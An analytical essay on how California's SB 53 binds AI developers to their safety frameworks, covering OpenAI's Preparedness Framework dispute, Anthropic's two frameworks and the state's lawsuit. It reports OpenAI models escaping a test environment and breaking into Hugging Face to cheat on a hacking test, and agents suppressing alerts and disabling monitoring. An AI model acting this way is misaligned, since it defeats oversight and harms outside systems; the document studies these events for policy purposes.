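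OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinions of its internal experts. It contested the Midas Project's reading of the Preparedness Framework but not the assumption that SB 53 bound it to that document. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the relevant documents that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

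The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, a security company that also tested it, reported that it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and solved none of a set of multi-stage attack challenges. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

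OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it. Had OpenAI been as cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading of the rule.

### Interpretation or modification

OpenAI's reading of the rule is looser than the critics' because it lets the company use a High but less autonomous model internally without misalignment safeguards. The note in the safety report therefore loosened the rule, unless the framework already meant this.

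The note resembles a report of an erratum at the IETF, since OpenAI claimed that its text didn't say what the writers had meant. But IETF area directors decide whether to accept a technical erratum, and they can check it against a public record of the discussions. OpenAI accepted its own correction, and outsiders have no record of what the framework's writers intended in April 2025. A document from that time explaining the rule would be strong evidence for OpenAI. OpenAI's earlier practice can't help show what they meant, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity.

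Lawyers can interpret disputed wording by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, as the European Commission's report on the code of practice does for each measure. The ordinary meaning of OpenAI's rule favours the critics. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", a condition that depends on how the company uses the model, not on the model's autonomy. The rule's purpose gives OpenAI a better argument, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to succeed in stealing its own weights or sabotaging research. But someone who can't measure autonomy might reasonably want the safeguards anyway.

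I would call the note a modification rather than a clarification because it added a condition. OpenAI conceded that readers could take the old text the other way, and it announced the new condition only when a model's compliance depended on it.

Whether OpenAI interpreted its framework or materially modified it matters legally. A material modification would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification by 7 March, while an interpretation would not. Under SB 53, a company is also supposed to use a safety report like this one to explain how it followed its rules, so the rules should be clear before the report is published.

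OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by publishing a new version of the framework on 4 February with a short justification, as SB 53 allowed. Critics would have called the change a loosening, and the debate would have been about whether it was sensible.

Other developers have had similar disputes. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out more. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been using all along. Elon Musk's xAI released a coding model that scored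 71.9 per cent on a dishonesty test, although its framework set a limit of 50 per cent. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A company can decide what counts as a new model, or which models a limit covers, without changing its framework's wording.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 may not enforce a company's best-known framework. Gallagher writes that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding protections attached to them.

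"Anthropic follows its safety framework" could therefore refer to its Responsible Scaling Policy or its compliance framework, and like any conformity claim it needs the document's name and version. If Anthropic skipped an outside review that the policy required, it would break the policy, but it would break SB 53's duty to comply only if the compliance framework also required the review. Anthropic could also drop a pledge from the policy without having to justify the change to California, provided that the compliance framework stayed the same.

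SB 53 applies in part to the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerns. If Anthropic skipped the review but announced that it had taken place, it could face a penalty for the announcement.

Gallagher treats the arrangement as a way to minimize legal commitments. It might also protect the more ambitious voluntary policy, since a company that risked a penalty for every promise in that policy would have a reason to promise less. Someone who reads that the law now binds Anthropic to its own framework could easily mistake that framework for the voluntary policy.

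### The argument over "Critical"

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Several safety experts told Nolan that at least one of the models appeared to have reached Critical, the higher level in the Preparedness Framework.

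A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the July attack, but he saw room for dispute over "all severity levels". If the phrase means that the model must find flaws of every severity, it might have to show that it could take over the core of an operating system, which the attack may not have involved. If flaws of any severity count, the test is much easier to meet. This affects only the first way of reaching Critical. Under the second, the dispute would be over whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new.

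People also disagree about what a Critical rating requires. Calvin read the framework as requiring OpenAI to implement safeguards before continuing development. In the weaker wording that Nolan quotes, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" the standards that its safeguards and security controls would have to meet. Read literally, this wording would let the company resume work once it had written those standards down.

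OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after its review. The following month, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. Pausing some work may not amount to halting development, though waiting for the security is stricter than the literal wording.

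The February note also counted against OpenAI in July, even though its interpretation was convenient for the company. OpenAI had written in it that High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy together called for misalignment safeguards. Johnston pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had that autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

The attack apparently didn't trigger SB 53's separate duty to report critical safety incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold, which generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer can break its own framework without causing an incident that it must report.

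### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The case is based mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, which are cited on the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The title page does not cite SB 53. The case also relies on OpenAI's promises. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not name the Preparedness Framework. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes claims of public nuisance, deceptive statements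 about safety, and developing powerful models without safeguards to match the risk.

A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on what "High" or "Critical" meant. The nuisance claim is about the danger to the public, and OpenAI can't reduce its duties under that claim by publishing a new version of its framework. The old wording matters more to the deception claim. A court would have to compare what OpenAI told the public in March with what it was doing then, and a clarification in November can't change what people read.

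The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the state's investigations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Misalignment safeguards, the subject of the February dispute, are meant to address such behaviour.

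### Which version should apply

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework but doesn't specify which version applies to a model trained under one version and released under another. Suppose a developer begins training a model in February under version 1 of its framework, which requires an outside test before release. It begins using the model internally in April. On 1 June, it adopts version 2, which drops the test and requires live monitoring of internal use. It releases the model on 10 June.

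| Version that binds | Internal use from April | Release on 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force when training began | No monitoring, even after 1 June | Outside test required |
| The one in force at release | Monitoring required from April, before anyone had written the rule | No outside test |
| The one in force on the day of each activity | Monitoring from 1 June | No outside test |
| The same, but loosenings wait 30 days | Monitoring from 1 June | Outside test required |

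Fixing the framework version at the start of training stops a company from dropping a test because its new model would fail it. But it also exempts the model from every later improvement to the framework and keeps useless tests in force throughout development. Fixing the version at release is worse, because the company could loosen the rules for internal use after the risky period was over. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and one of the models involved had not been released.

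The most natural reading of a continuing duty to comply is that each activity must follow the version of the framework in force that day. This reading also applies new protections to old models. Its weakness is that a developer could loosen its framework just before a release. A 30-day wait before any loosening takes effect would solve most of that problem. A developer that discovered a rule was harmful could ask an outside reviewer to waive the wait.

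On this approach, the framework as it stood before 5 February governed OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex up to the release, and the note can serve only as evidence of what that text meant. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI has since asked California to regulate the period before release, by having SB 53 require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate new models. One executive he interviewed, Darren Kimura of AI Squared, thinks the cost of this monitoring could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

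Any of these rules would work better if developers recorded which version of a framework they applied to each decision. The note in the GPT-5.3-Codex report refers to "our Preparedness Framework" without a version number or date, so a reader who looks up the framework after its next revision may find a condition that wasn't there when OpenAI released the model.
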